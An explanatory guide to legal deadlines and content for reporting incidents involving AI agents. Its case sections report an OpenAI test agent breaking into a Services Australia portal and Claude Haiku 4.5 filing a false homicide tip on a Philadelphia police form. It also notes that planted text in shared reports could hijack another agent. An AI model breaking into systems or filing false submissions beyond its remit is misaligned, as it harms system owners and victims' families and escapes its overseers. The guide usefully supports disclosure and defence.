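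| US securities rules, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | US companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission | A material cybersecurity incident | When the company decides that it is material | Four business days |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure organisations, once the rule takes effect | A qualifying incident or a ransom payment | On reasonable belief that the incident occurred, or on payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom |

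GDPR's definition of a breach includes the unauthorised alteration or loss of personal data as well as its theft. If the furniture shop's agent changes 180 delivery addresses without permission, that can count as a breach even if no data leaves the shop and no attacker is involved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. An organisation that plans to report within 72 hours will meet either deadline.

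Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the duty to report should in practice begin on those dates too, but a company that makes such systems should have a lawyer confirm this against the published text. A shop's support agent isn't normally high-risk.

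US securities rules require a company to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it, so it can't postpone its filing by putting off that decision. The rules also cover incidents on other companies' systems, so a breach at a model provider can require its customer to file.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) doesn't yet require anyone to report incidents. Its final rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other US reporting laws may still apply, including state data breach laws.

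### Laws for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours. Neither law applies to a company that only uses a model.

A customer can't rely on these laws to learn of a breach either. The reports go to the state, and California's definition covers the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. It doesn't cover the theft of customers' prompts. To learn of such a theft, the customer depends on data protection law and the notice period in its contract.

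### A worked example: three weeks late

In this invented example, the shop's model provider emails on a Monday to say that an intruder stole prompts three weeks earlier. The prompts contained customers' names, addresses and complaints. The shop is the controller, and the provider and the gateway company are processors. If the provider also used the prompts for its own purposes, such as training a model, it would be a controller for that use and would have its own duty to report.

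| When | What happens | Effect on notices |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, three weeks earlier | The intruder copies the prompts | None, because nobody knows |
| Friday, 15:00 | The provider confirms the theft | The provider has to tell the shop without undue delay |
| Monday, 09:00 | The shop's analyst reads the provider's email | The shop's 72 hours begin |
| Monday, 14:00 | A search of saved prompts finds 12 customers' passwords | The shop warns those 12 people the same day |
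| Wednesday, 12:00 | The provider still can't say which prompts the intruder took | The shop sends the regulator a first report, with an estimate of the number of people |
| Thursday, 09:00 | | The 72 hours end |
| The next Tuesday | The provider identifies the stolen prompts, which concern 3,100 customers | The shop updates its report and writes to the others |

The shop's time limit for reporting the incident starts when the provider tells it, so the shop isn't already three weeks late. The provider may have to explain why it waited from Friday until Monday to tell the shop. If the provider's email had arrived on Saturday and nobody at the shop had opened it, the shop would have had a weak excuse for counting from Monday.

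The shop is British, and the UK's version of GDPR has the same 72-hour limit as the EU's and also lets a controller supply information in stages. The first report can leave out the exact number of customers and how the intruder got in, if the shop says what is missing and supplies it later. NIS2, DORA and Article 73 also allow an incomplete first report, and a US company can amend its securities filing. The shop should send the 12 warnings without waiting for the provider's list, because those customers can change their passwords immediately. For the other 3,100, names and addresses alone might not meet the "high risk" test, but some complaints may mention a disability or a date when the house will be empty.

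Other organisations would face different deadlines after the same email. An EU hospital covered by NIS2 would owe an early warning by 09:00 on Tuesday if the incident was significant. An EU bank that classified the incident as major at 15:00 on Monday would have until 19:00 that day to report it. A listed US company that judged it material on Wednesday would have until the following Tuesday to disclose it.

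### The Medicare portal: 83 days

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal model on research questions, including one about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent read anyone's medical records.

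Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its timeline of the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of old test runs. The team emailed Services Australia on 10 September, but used an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found the email almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

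OpenAI said it had delayed telling the government because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a generic inbox.

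OpenAI's team had documented the breach 54 days after it happened, and the email went out 29 days later. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of awareness would have cut the total from 83 days to about 57. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff.

The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the OpenAI Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, so no new reporting deadline applies yet. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

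### The Philadelphia tip: 81 days

On 18 July, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form as though it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam.

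Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October about a false homicide tip that Claude had submitted to their unsolved murder website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

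Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after notifying the police. The report places the tip in the category of cases where a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it found to be minimal. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations in the report, partly at their request, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

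Most of the duties in the table wouldn't cover either case well, because they protect personal data or an organisation's own services, and a false tip disrupts someone else's work without any theft. An organisation whose agent acts on someone else's system should still tell the owner, because only the owner can remove a false entry or check what the agent changed.

The owner can also better judge whether the access mattered. OpenAI decided that a fourth Australian case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, didn't meet its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". In the Victorian health department's case, OpenAI said that whether the data should have been accessible depended on the agency's policies. When in doubt, it is safer to send a short notice and let the owner decide.

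Anthropic made the better choice when it disclosed break-ins by its models early and corrected the count later. The main argument for waiting is that early findings are often wrong, and its first count was incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a quick search of about 141,000 test transcripts, done so that the company could disclose the break-ins. Anthropic reported three in July, then discovered that the search had missed some transcripts and reported a fourth in September. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Waiting for that search would have delayed the first three notices for the sake of one more case.

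### What a notice should contain

Mittwald gave each group of customers different advice, and the same approach works for everyone else an incident affects.

| Recipient | What to tell them | What they can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The kind of breach, the approximate number of people and records, likely consequences, steps taken, a contact | Ask questions and advise on telling the public |
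| Customers | What happened and when, which of their data leaked, what a thief might do with it, a contact | Change a reused password, or distrust a call about their order |
| Suppliers and vendors | The accounts, keys and messages involved, with times; any order or payment request to ignore | Revoke keys, stop a payment, search their own logs |
| Owners of other systems | The agent's network address and account, its exact requests, and what it read, wrote or deleted | Find the activity, undo it, close the way in |

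Criminals imitate breach notices, so a notice to customers should tell them to open the shop's website themselves rather than ask them to enter a password through a link.

Every notice should separate what staff have confirmed from what they haven't checked. In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 28 September the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from the agency (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). A recipient who trusted the first email might have left working passwords in place for 18 days. If the sender hasn't finished checking, the notice should advise replacing any password or key the agent could have reached.

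Suppose the shop's agent has filed false collection requests on a courier's public website. A first notice could read:

> On 6 December, between 02:10 and 02:40 UTC, our AI agent submitted 30 false collection requests through your public form. Please cancel them; the reference numbers are attached. We have stopped the agent and saved its logs. We have not yet checked whether it opened other pages on your site. We will write again by 17:00 UTC on 7 December. You can reach our duty analyst at any hour on the number below.

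Lawyers should read the notice before it goes out, since it may admit unauthorised access, but they should finish within hours. The sender should then send it to the security contact that many organisations list in a `security.txt` file on their websites, and also phone the main office. If nobody acknowledges the notice within a few hours, the sender can ask the national cyber security agency to pass it on.

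### Sharing what happened with other defenders

Voluntary sharing helps organisations that the incident hasn't reached yet. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative accepts reports and passes anonymised versions to other participants. ATLAS follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary intrusion techniques, and CISA's new reporting form uses ATT&CK. CISA also accepts voluntary reports and can protect the information in them from public disclosure, according to Mascellino.

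Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where members warn one another. A retail ISAC would be the shop's quickest way to reach others with similar support agents. The public AI Incident Database is more useful for studying past cases. It lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707 and dates it 18 June. The Australian documents give 19 June, probably because of the time difference. Reports should therefore give times in UTC.

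CoSAI recommends sharing anonymised descriptions of attackers' methods. For an abused agent, a useful report includes the planted text, where the agent read it, the tool calls that followed and the step that stopped them. For a malicious MCP server, other members need the package name, affected versions and file hashes. The shop should leave out customers' data and working keys. It can send a warning before it knows the full cause. It should put the planted text in a clearly labelled, password-protected file, because another member's AI agent may read the report and follow the instructions in it.
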